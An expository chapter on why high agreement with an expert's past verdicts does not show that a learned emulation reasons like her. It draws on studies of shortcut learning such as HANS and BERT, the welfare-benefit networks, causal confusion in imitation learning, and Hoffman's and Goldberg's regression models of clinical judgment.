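Bench-Capon ran this harder test on his networks, and their scores fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half the test cases were eligible, a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would have scored about 83%, so the networks had probably also learned some of those four badly.

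### Changing the record

Bench-Capon tried to repair the fault by training new networks on cases in which every ineligible applicant failed a single condition. The network with three hidden layers reached only about 80% accuracy. The other two scored 97.91% and 98.08% on applicants with single failures. They handled age better than the faulty networks had, with the correct five-year gap between women and men, but they were still too lenient, accepting women from about 45 and men from about 50. On the original test they scored 99.25% and 99.00%, almost exactly what the faulty networks had scored, so nobody could have used that test to tell the better networks from the worse ones.

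The results from three small networks might reflect the limits of 1993 software. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the study with modern methods and much more data. Their networks reached 99% accuracy but still failed to learn the first and last conditions, on age and distance. When the researchers reduced the law to these two conditions, the networks learned both. The networks could therefore represent the conditions, but could reach high accuracy on the full data without learning them.

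Steging and colleagues built test sets that measure each condition separately, an early form of the contrast cases discussed later. In the age set, every applicant meets the other five conditions, while age and sex vary over their full range, so only a network that has learned the age condition can do well. The table gives the results that Steging, Renooij and Verheij report in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* for networks with one hidden layer. "Mixed" cases may fail several conditions, and "single" cases fail only one.

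| Training cases | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age and sex test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.4% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

After training on 2,400 mixed cases, the networks performed at about chance on the dedicated tests. Training on twenty times as many mixed cases raised their accuracy only to 60% and 64%, while training on 2,400 cases with single failures raised it to about 86%. The smaller single-failure set also lowered accuracy on the mixed test, from 98.97% to 96.13%. A developer who chose the network with the highest accuracy on the mixed test would therefore have chosen the one that ignored the applicants' ages.

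Tools that rank inputs by importance did not reliably expose the problem. Steging and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. For the networks trained on 50,000 mixed cases, SHAP ranked distance and patient type as important. The networks did use both facts, but the ranking did not show that they combined them wrongly.

The welfare benefit is fictional, so Steging and colleagues also worked with Dutch tort law, the rules on when someone must pay for damage. They described each case by ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. One condition for payment is imputability, roughly whether the wrongful act can be attributed to the person. Networks trained on 500 cases had 98% to 99% accuracy on ordinary tests. On a dedicated set of 128 cases, in which only imputability decided the outcome, they scored between 91% and 94%. That is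 only a little better than the 87.5% a network would have scored by always ordering payment, since 112 of the 128 cases called for it.

Steging and colleagues report that their network with three hidden layers wrongly ordered payment in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable. The accuracy they give for the same network implies only about two thirds. By either figure, the network mostly disregarded whether the act was imputable. When they trained networks on data that covered all 1,024 cases, the fault disappeared almost entirely, but they note that a simple lookup table would then have done just as well.

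All these repairs depended on knowing the law in advance. Bench-Capon could produce applicants who failed on age alone because he had written the age condition. A developer who doesn't know what the researcher considers can't tell whether a set of her reviews resembles the mixed cases or the single failures. Bench-Capon thought real claims might resemble the single failures, because people seldom apply for a benefit unless they nearly qualify, but he did not consider this conclusive. Research proposals could resemble either kind. Authors who know a reviewer's standards will submit near misses, while careless authors tend to get several things wrong, so a developer can learn little from their proposals about which fault led to the rejection.

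### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

The most serious objection to the underdetermination argument comes from neuroscience. Researchers had found that networks trained only to categorize images, without any brain data, could predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, explained this with what they call the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks can be done in fewer ways, so any two systems that succeed at them are likely to be more alike. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories, so a brain and a machine that can both do this probably have something in common.

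The principle suggests that toy examples are misleading in the researcher's case. Her real verdicts cover many kinds of proposal, with varied strengths and flaws. A system might not be able to predict them across that range unless it checked, in some way, whether each experiment could fail. If so, many rules could fit the record in theory, but only a few would in practice, and those would resemble hers.

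Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one. The harder task therefore can't have more solutions, a principle they call a tautology. They treat its use in research as a heuristic and do not claim that any task has only one solution. A developer needs more than the definition guarantees. Eliminating some rules with a harder task can't increase the worst disagreement between any two that remain, but it might not reduce it either. A thousand extra proposals may eliminate many odd rules but not the interpretability shortcut, if the two features coincide in all thousand.

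The welfare experiments fit the principle well in this sense of "harder". Networks trained on 50,000 single failures also did well on mixed cases, while networks trained on mixed cases did badly on single failures. The single-failure task was thus harder in roughly Cao and Yamins's sense, and the networks had to learn conditions they could otherwise ignore. Adding more mixed cases made the task longer but not much harder.

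Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the principle on 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. In one of the four tasks, a network had to remember the latest signal on each of several channels, and the researchers added channels to make the task harder. For each version, they trained 50 networks from different starting points until all performed about equally well. As the tasks became harder, the networks' internal patterns of activity became more alike, although their connection strengths became less alike. When the researchers doubled the length of the trials, the networks trained on harder tasks also differed less in the size of their errors.

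This supports Cao and Yamins, though it applies only partly to emulations. Huang and colleagues measured how much the networks' average error varied, but two networks can have the same average error while failing on different cases. They also describe the effects of harder tasks and stronger feature learning on behavior as mixed. Every network in the study came from the same kind of training. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalizes each new network when its internal activity can be predicted from that of earlier networks. On standard neuroscience tasks, the method found solutions that ordinary training misses, and some of these did better on difficult unfamiliar tests. So ordinary networks may resemble each other partly because of how they were trained. A researcher learned to review proposals by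 a different procedure than her emulation did, and her way of reviewing could be one that ordinary training seldom finds.

The tasks in that work were fairly simple, and a defender of the principle could reply that the alternatives would vanish if the tasks were hard enough. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of this for networks built in layers. They measure a task's difficulty by how many units it forces a layer to use. If two networks with no redundant units solve a sufficiently hard task, and a simple linear formula can convert the activity in one network's last layer into that of the other, then with rare exceptions the earlier layers correspond too, unit by unit. They leave open whether real networks and brains lack redundancy in the required sense, and whether training tends to lead to the exceptions.

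Even if both answers are favorable, the theorem requires more information than a developer has. It compares the graded activity of whole layers over all the inputs in the task, while the researcher's record contains only approvals and rejections of the proposals she happened to receive. A match over one set of inputs also doesn't guarantee a match outside it.

### What the test questions must include

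The contravariance principle can reassure a developer only if the test is hard for the rules the developer wants to exclude. A test that is hard for people may not be hard for those rules. A researcher may need a week to assess a highly technical proposal, but the shortcut will still judge it correctly if it contains interpretability evidence and its experiment could fail. A proposal with only one of those two features would expose the shortcut, even if it were easy for a person to assess.

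The level of agreement required to pass also matters. In the six-condition illustration, a developer who accepts 97% agreement will accept a network that ignores two conditions, and one who requires 98% will still accept a network that ignores one. The developer can't always raise the standard, because experts are not perfectly consistent. If the researcher would reverse 5% of her own verdicts on a second reading, nobody can expect an emulation to match 99% of them, and a missing condition that changes only 0.8% of verdicts will be hidden by her own inconsistency. With single-failure cases, the same omission changes 8.3% of verdicts, which is easier to detect.

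Variety therefore helps only if it separates considerations that usually go together. In the running example, twenty proposals with either interpretability evidence or an experiment that could fail, but not both, would have shown that the emulation's reasoning differed from the expert's, while two thousand with both or neither would only have improved its record. But a developer would think to assemble those twenty only after suspecting that the emulation used interpretability evidence in place of something else, and an emulation that used a different substitute, one nobody has thought of, could pass the same test.

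## How learning systems come to rely on the wrong features

During training, the emulation in the running example learned to rely on interpretability evidence without being instructed to, although the same proposals also showed whether each experiment could fail. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that gives correct verdicts on familiar questions by relying on a feature that only happens to accompany the relevant one.

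### Why the easy feature wins

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which are smaller, always appear at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, and nothing in the pictures indicates that people want it to use shape. The network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

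The emulation could have learned its shortcut in the same way. Several features of a proposal predict the researcher's verdict, and training rewards using any of them because the loss depends only on the verdict. The system improves fastest by using the feature it can detect most easily. Interpretability evidence is easy to detect because it comes with a distinctive vocabulary, while checking whether an experiment could fail requires working through its possible results.

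Once the easy feature predicts most verdicts, training puts little pressure on the system to learn another. A common loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the system gives to the recorded verdict. In the usual setup, each case pushes the system toward that verdict with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. A case at even odds (*p* = 0.5) pushes 25 times as hard as one with *p* = 0.98. Geirhos and colleagues note that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that the standard training algorithm also favors simple functions.

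Which feature is easiest to learn depends on the machine. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used position in this way, because it applies the same detectors across the whole picture. Other networks rely on fine patterns that people can hardly see. So a developer can't identify the likely shortcuts just by asking which ones a lazy human reviewer would take.

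More data of the same kind may not help, because many shortcuts reflect real patterns. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can recognize most of them by the grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. In another of Geirhos and colleagues' examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia. An emulation of an expert could similarly identify the laboratory behind a proposal and return the verdict the expert usually gives that laboratory's proposals.

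Amazon's experimental hiring tool is closer to an emulation because it learned from past human decisions about applicants. It came to favor men, and removing names would not have fixed this, because it could infer gender from clues such as the name of a women's college. If the recruiters had favored men, the tool had copied one of their actual reasons, but if they had favored some other quality that more of the male applicants had, it had learned a shortcut. The recruiters' decisions alone might not show which of these had happened.

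People easily miss shortcuts because they assume a machine that performs like a person also works like one. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which rats seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by color but were smelling the paint. They advise researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score.

### Judging sentences by their words

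A well-known demonstration comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A program can get this right by checking that every word of the second sentence is in the first. But with the same rule, it would wrongly accept that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge."

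McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that language models used three such rules:

- **Lexical overlap:** accept the second sentence if all its words appear in the first. This rule wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- **Subsequence:** accept it if it appears in the first as an unbroken string of words. This rule wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced."
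- **Constituent:** accept it if it forms a complete grammatical unit of the first. This rule wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

The models were trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that supported the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right in 89% of the cases where it applied. The exceptions made up less than 0.07% of the collection, and a model that got them all wrong would hardly have lowered its score. A model could also have handled 133 of the exceptions by keeping the overlap rule and learning that a missing "not" means a contradiction, because in those pairs the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not.

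McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to distinguish reliance on these rules from real understanding. For each rule, they wrote five sentence patterns on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples of each pattern. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a sentence just because it described something absurd, such as a book reading a student.

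They tested four models that represented sentences in different ways. DA ignored word order, ESIM read words in sequence, and SPINN used a grammatical analysis. BERT, then among the best language models, had already learned from a large body of text. The table gives the models' accuracy on the ordinary test and on the HANS examples where each rule fails.

| Model | Ordinary test | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
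|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing would have scored 50% on the HANS examples. All four models scored at least 93% where the rules gave the right answer, so they were accepting nearly every sentence that the rules accepted. This is why they scored far below chance on the exceptions.

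Three linguists scored 97% on the test and 95 online workers averaged 76%, so it was not simply too hard. The workers were about equally accurate whether the rules gave the right answer or the wrong one, so the rules probably did not cause their mistakes.

BERT could probably identify the subject of a sentence, since earlier work had shown that it handles subject-verb agreement. Yet it scored 0% on examples that swapped the subject and object, such as judging whether "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor." McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training data had not made clear how this ability applied to the task. An emulation might likewise be able to explain, when asked, whether an experiment could fail, but not use that ability when predicting the researcher's verdict.

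McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples with the same patterns as HANS to the training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%, while its score on the ordinary test barely changed (84.1% to 84.4%). To find out whether BERT had only memorized the patterns, they retrained it with some of them left out. It handled some of the missing patterns well. But when it had seen passive sentences only in examples where the answer was no, it learned a new shortcut and rejected every valid inference from a passive sentence, a kind it had handled perfectly before.

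### One hundred copies with the same score

A single trained model might fail by chance, so McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. They varied only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final component that produced the answer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On average, any two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions.

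However, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on HANS examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. On swaps of subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Some models had thus learned to use word order to a degree, while others with nearly the same score on the ordinary test had not. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training could lead to many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that which one a model reached depended on small accidents.

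Later work supports the view that these were separate solutions. The 2023 paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models. The models that did well on the overlap examples lay in different basins from those that did badly. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low loss, separated from other basins by settings with higher loss.

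A developer could train several emulations of the researcher and look for proposals on which they disagree. Disagreement could reveal a shortcut that only some of them take, but agreement would not prove much, because they could all take the same one. For example, none of the 100 models scored above 14% on HANS examples where the subsequence rule fails.

### Whether stronger models still do it

BERT is a small model by current standards. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested six more capable models on multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer.

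All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o fell by 26 to 37 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning was the same in both versions, so a model that relied on it should have kept its score.

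Some of the loss may have occurred because "none" is a harder answer to reach. On an ordinary question, a doctor can choose the best of several doubtful options, but to answer "none" she must be confident that every other option is wrong. Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors on the changed questions, so it is unclear how much a person's score would have fallen. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same difficulty. With only 68 questions, the gap between the two reasoning models could be due to chance, but the larger gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama probably is not.

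In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose maintenance work for industrial equipment, using a test that reversed the facts in the question. They started from 118 expert-written rules for 16 types of equipment. Each rule links sensor readings, such as a temperature above a certain limit for two hours, with the faults a technician should look for. The researchers turned these rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 73.6% across equipment types, while nine human practitioners averaged 45% on a sample.

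De Silva and colleagues then reversed the comparisons, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "None of the above", which was now correct. In a first test of three models, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original answer 63.4% of the time, more often than the other two models. When the researchers extended the test to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, no model chose "None of the above" in more than 24% of cases.

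In the same study, five experts rated Mistral Large's explanations of its answers to 27 of the original questions. In 85% of the paired ratings, both experts were favorable, although their agreement was only modest after allowing for chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did not write these explanations, so the ratings do not show that the same model explained its answers well and then ignored the readings. But they do show that favorable reviews of explanations on ordinary questions are weak evidence about how a model will respond when the facts change.

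Some of the original answers might still have made sense after the reversal. A stuck valve, for example, can make a room too cold as well as too hot. De Silva and colleagues checked the changed questions by hand, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. To test whether models were matching words, as BERT had, they also replaced each word that a question shared with exactly one of its options. The four leading models lost only about two percentage points. The researchers think the models recognize the general form of a rule and recall what usually goes with it, without checking whether its conditions hold.

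In April 2026, Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published a study that tested 21 models on 29 standardized patient cases. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* lists GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4 among the models. When given all the relevant information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. But HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models did worse at listing the possible illnesses, which a doctor does before choosing between them. A correct diagnosis was therefore poor evidence that a model could carry out the earlier steps. This does not prove that the models used shortcuts, because listing possibilities is a separate skill.

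More capable models show a smaller gap on some tests but not on others. The reasoning models in Bedi and colleagues' study lost less accuracy than the others. When De Silva and colleagues increased the number of options from four to ten, the leading models lost about a fifth of their accuracy, while some smaller ones lost over 60%. But on the reversed questions, the model with the best ordinary score kept the old answer most often of the first three models. More capable models seem to do better on harder versions of familiar questions, but these results do not show that they check whether the familiar answer still applies. None of these tests covers models released since the summer of 2026, which might do better.

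### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Because an emulation learns by copying a person's decisions, it can also mistake an effect of a decision for the reason behind it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two versions of a system that learns to drive from a human's recorded trips. One version sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees only the road. Both predict the recorded braking well, but the version that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It fails when it has to drive, because the light comes on only after someone brakes.

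De Haan and colleagues trained systems to play simple video games and displayed the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, this information helped the system predict human-style demonstrations held out from training but made it worse at playing. They found the same pattern in earlier work by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game. A system that could see the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that could not, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

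In those cases, the system's own actions changed what it saw next. An emulation that reviews separate proposals does not have that problem, but its training record may still contain effects of the researcher's decisions. Suppose she asks every team she approves to add a plan for storing its data, and the archive keeps only the final version of each proposal. The emulation can learn to approve proposals because they include a storage plan. It will do very well on held-out proposals from the archive, then reject new submissions that lack a plan because nobody has asked for one yet.

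Resubmitted proposals create a similar problem. If the researcher usually repeats her first verdict when a team resubmits, an emulation with access to that verdict may learn to copy it. This works as long as the first verdict is hers. When the emulation handles both rounds, it will repeat its own mistakes, and the second verdict will appear to confirm the first.

The developer can prevent both errors by training on exactly what the researcher saw before she decided, without any earlier verdicts. That requires knowing which parts of the record came later. When nobody knows, de Haan and colleagues propose testing possible causes. If each of a situation's *n* features may or may not influence the expert, there are 2^*n* possible sets of causes. They train one system that can act on any of these sets by switching features on and off. Then they find the situations where these versions disagree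 most and ask the expert what to do. If the expert is unavailable, they let the versions act and compare the results.

In their experiments, this took far fewer questions than a standard method that repeatedly consults the expert. A developer could use it to choose a few informative proposals for the researcher to judge. But someone would first have to divide proposals into suitable features, and if the researcher is unavailable, there may be no quick measure of success like the score in a game. Asking for comparisons instead of verdicts does not remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes work by Tien and colleagues in which systems learned from people's choices between pairs of robot movements but still mistook accompanying features for the ones people cared about, even after many comparisons.

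### Evidence that never reached the record

Sometimes the record leaves out what the expert was responding to. In the driving example, the driver brakes because a pedestrian steps into the road. If the camera does not capture the pedestrian, the brake light may be the best clue the system has. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the danger on the road as a hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded cause of two recorded events. The danger makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) analyzes the example the same way.

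Suppose a researcher's record includes 20 proposals from one laboratory, each promising to abandon its method if an experiment failed. She rejected 18 of them because she learned by phone that the team did not mean it. The record contains the promises and her verdicts but not what she learned by phone, so an emulation trained on it can match 18 of the 20 verdicts by rejecting everything from that laboratory. If new leaders take over and start keeping such promises, the researcher will begin to approve the laboratory's proposals, but the emulation will continue to reject them.

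A larger model would not solve this, because the text may contain nothing that separates a sincere promise from an insincere one. More reviews would only make the emulation's estimate of how often the laboratory was insincere in the past more precise. Even if the emulation gave as much weight as the researcher does to whether an experiment could fail, it would reach different verdicts because it would lack her evidence.

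The developer could ask the researcher to note what she knew beyond the text, or at least to mark the proposals where outside knowledge mattered. The emulation could then learn to ask for that information or decline to answer. This works best if she does it at the time, because years later she may not remember a call or realize that it influenced her.

### Recalling what the expert has already said

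An emulation can also agree with the expert without judging anything. Many emulations start from a language model whose training text may include her essays, interviews and published reviews. If somebody asks about a proposal she has discussed in public, the model may repeat her opinion. It then works like Block's lookup machine, but only for questions whose answers it has stored.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a human equivalent, a student called Bob who learns a chapter of history by heart. He does better on a multiple-choice exam than Alice, who has tried to understand the subject, but his method would fail on questions that require him to use what he knows. They add that a lookup table would do as well as a trained network if the aim were only to reproduce the labels people gave to a dataset.

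Recall can greatly inflate an agreement score. Suppose a developer tests an emulation of a researcher on 200 questions, and the underlying language model was trained on her answers to 150 of them. If the emulation reproduces all of those answers and agrees with her on 60% of the other 50, it agrees on 180 out of 200, or 90%. On questions she has never discussed, it may agree with her only 60% of the time. Holding questions back from the developer's own training data does not prevent this, because the language model may have been trained on the answers before the developer started.

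Replacing a familiar answer, as Bedi and colleagues did, can help expose recall. Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, whom they cite, had earlier proposed this as a general way to tell reasoning from memorization. A developer could take a proposal that the researcher has praised in public and rewrite it so that its experiment can no longer fail. If the emulation still approves the proposal, it may be repeating her published opinion, but it may also be relying on interpretability evidence that the rewrite left in place. Comparing how often it agrees with her published and unpublished verdicts on similar proposals would help show which mistake it had made.

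An emulation of a researcher that relies on recalling her published opinions can give outdated verdicts. If she praised a type of experiment ten years ago and has since changed her mind without writing about it, the emulation will give her old verdict. Her essays are still a legitimate source, since they may contain reasons that apply to new proposals, and a colleague who had read them would also predict her verdicts better.

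## Models that predict a judge while reasoning differently

The systems described so far did well on familiar cases and failed when the cases changed. Since the 1960s, psychologists have had more success by fitting simple sums to experts' judgments, without claiming that experts think in sums. These sums were often more accurate than the experts. This is the best evidence that matching experts' conclusions can sometimes be enough.

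### Fitting a sum to a clinician

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wanted to describe what happens between the information a clinician receives and the judgment the clinician gives. He looked for a formula that would turn the information into the judgment, rather than using introspection or brain measurements. This required strict control over what the clinician saw, so every clinician received the same short list of numbers, such as test scores, for each patient.

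The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + A_kX_k

J is the predicted judgment, the X's are the cues (pieces of information), and the A's are their weights. Multiple regression finds the weights that make the sum correlate as highly as possible with the judge's ratings.

Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated the same people again several days later. For Judge 15, a weighted sum of the cues correlated 0.95 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The judge's reliability across the two sets of ratings was only 0.88, and after Hoffman corrected for this inconsistency, the sum accounted for all the variation in the ratings. For Judge 18, the corrected correlation was 0.91, which left about 18% of the variation unexplained.

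Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the weights Hoffman had calculated. Judge 15's agreed less well, although the weighted sum predicted Judge 15's verdicts almost perfectly. This is evidence from only two judges, but it illustrates how a model can predict someone's verdicts without matching that person's account of them.

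Regression weights don't always show which cues a judge used. Suppose one cue correlates 0.4 with the judgments, a second doesn't correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.566. Hoffman points out that the second cue would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it. He therefore multiplied each weight by the cue's correlation with the judgments and divided by the square of the correlation between the weighted sum and the judgments. In this example, the results are 1 and 0. But this correction works only if the regression includes the cues the judge used. If one is missing, a cue that correlates with it may get its weight.

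Even perfect prediction would not reveal how a judge thinks. In Hoffman's example, a judge's ratings fit X + Y, but they fit the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY equally well because the two formulas always give the same number for positive scores. He compared this problem to telling apart the minerals calcite and aragonite. Both are calcium carbonate, so analyzing their composition can't distinguish them, but testing their hardness or optical properties can. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite because it has the same composition but a different structure. Hoffman borrowed the word for formulas that account for a person's judgments without establishing the underlying process.

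### How an average can hide a different rule

Hoffman's two formulas never disagree, but a model can also predict most of a judge's verdicts using a rule that sometimes gives a different one. Suppose a judge scores proposals from 1 to 10 for rigor and for importance, and accepts a proposal only if both scores are at least 6. A model accepts it if the average is at least 6. When the two scores are equal or one point apart, the judge and the model always agree. But if a proposal scores 9 and 4, the model accepts it because the average is 6.5, and the judge rejects it because of the 4. They disagree on 20 of the 100 possible pairs of scores, and in all 20 the model accepts a proposal that the judge rejects.

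Fitting the model more closely doesn't remove the difference. If all 100 pairs are equally common, the best bar for the average is 7.5, which reduces the disagreements to eight. But the model now rejects some balanced proposals that the judge would accept, such as one with two 7s, and it still accepts one with a 10 and a 5, which the judge would reject.

Hoffman tried to model a more complicated rule, described by a man he called Psychologist D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D said he looked for overall patterns, that some scores mattered only in pairs, and that extreme scores mattered most. Hoffman's model of these claims correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That is possible, but a weighted sum can predict a judge who uses a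 different rule, and Hoffman may have translated D's description badly.

### When the copy is more accurate

A copy of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when this happens, using an equation from the lens model of judgment, in which a judge sees the outcome only through the cues, as if through a lens:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

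- **r_a** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the actual outcomes.
- **R_e** is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum for predicting them.
- **R_s** is the correlation between the judgments and the best weighted sum for predicting them.
- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of these two sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as the outcomes require.
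- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses.

Regression divides the outcomes, and separately the judgments, into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder that doesn't correlate with any cue. Neither remainder correlates with either sum, so accuracy can come only from the match between the sums (G) and the match between the remainders (C). The other factors in the equation reflect how much of the variation in outcomes and judgments each part accounts for.

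Now replace the judge with the weighted sum that best predicts the judgments. This model follows its own weights perfectly, so its R_s is 1. The second half of the equation becomes zero, and the model's accuracy is

r_m = G R_e

The model is therefore more accurate than the judge if

G R_e (1 − R_s) > C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the weighted sum, and the right side is what the judge gains when those departures reflect something real.

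Suppose R_e is 0.5, R_s is 0.8, G is 0.75 and C is 0.05. The judge's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.300, plus 0.05 × 0.866 × 0.6 = 0.026, for a total of 0.326. The model's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The judge would be more accurate only if C were above about 0.14. The model correlates only 0.8 with the judge, and it is more accurate because it doesn't copy the judge's inconsistency, which a developer would reintroduce by demanding complete agreement.

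Goldberg tested this on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Staff there had diagnosed roughly half of the patients as psychotic and the others as neurotic. Each patient had 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used only these scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed they had to read the scores as a pattern, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

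Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's ratings without using the diagnoses, then compared the sum and the ratings with the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the sum was more accurate than the ratings. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the sums and 0.28 for the clinicians. G averaged 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. By the equation, the clinicians gained about 0.05 in correlation from noticing things the sums missed, but lost about 0.07 by applying their own weights inconsistently.

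The models' advantage was small and varied between hospitals, and neither the clinicians nor their models were very accurate. In one of the seven groups of patients, the typical clinician did clearly better than the model, with a correlation of 0.20 against 0.13.

The models also did well on patients they had not been fitted to. When Goldberg fitted them to half the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% of the models still beat their clinicians. When he fitted them to only a tenth, 72% did. But he made these groups by taking every second or every tenth patient from the same collection, so the new patients were similar to the ones used for fitting.

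If the models succeeded by removing inconsistency, they should lose their advantage over a judge who is already consistent. Goldberg created such a judge by averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, which cancels out much of their inconsistency. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a model of them correlated 0.33. There was little inconsistency left to remove, so the model's main effect was to discard whatever the clinicians had noticed that the sum didn't capture.

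This is a good argument for tolerating some disagreement between a researcher and her emulation. If she would reverse some of her verdicts on another day, the emulation need not copy the reversals. But Goldberg's clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so they had no other evidence that could explain departing from the sum. A researcher may have such evidence, and a model that leaves out her odd verdicts will lose the effect of that evidence along with her inconsistency.

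### Whether the judge's weights matter

Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of the judge "bootstrapping." In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked whether its success depended on the particular weights of the person modeled. He and Bernard Corrigan had put the cues on a common scale, then tried sums that weighted every cue equally and sums with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each cue counted. The table gives average correlations with the true outcomes.

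| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
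| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

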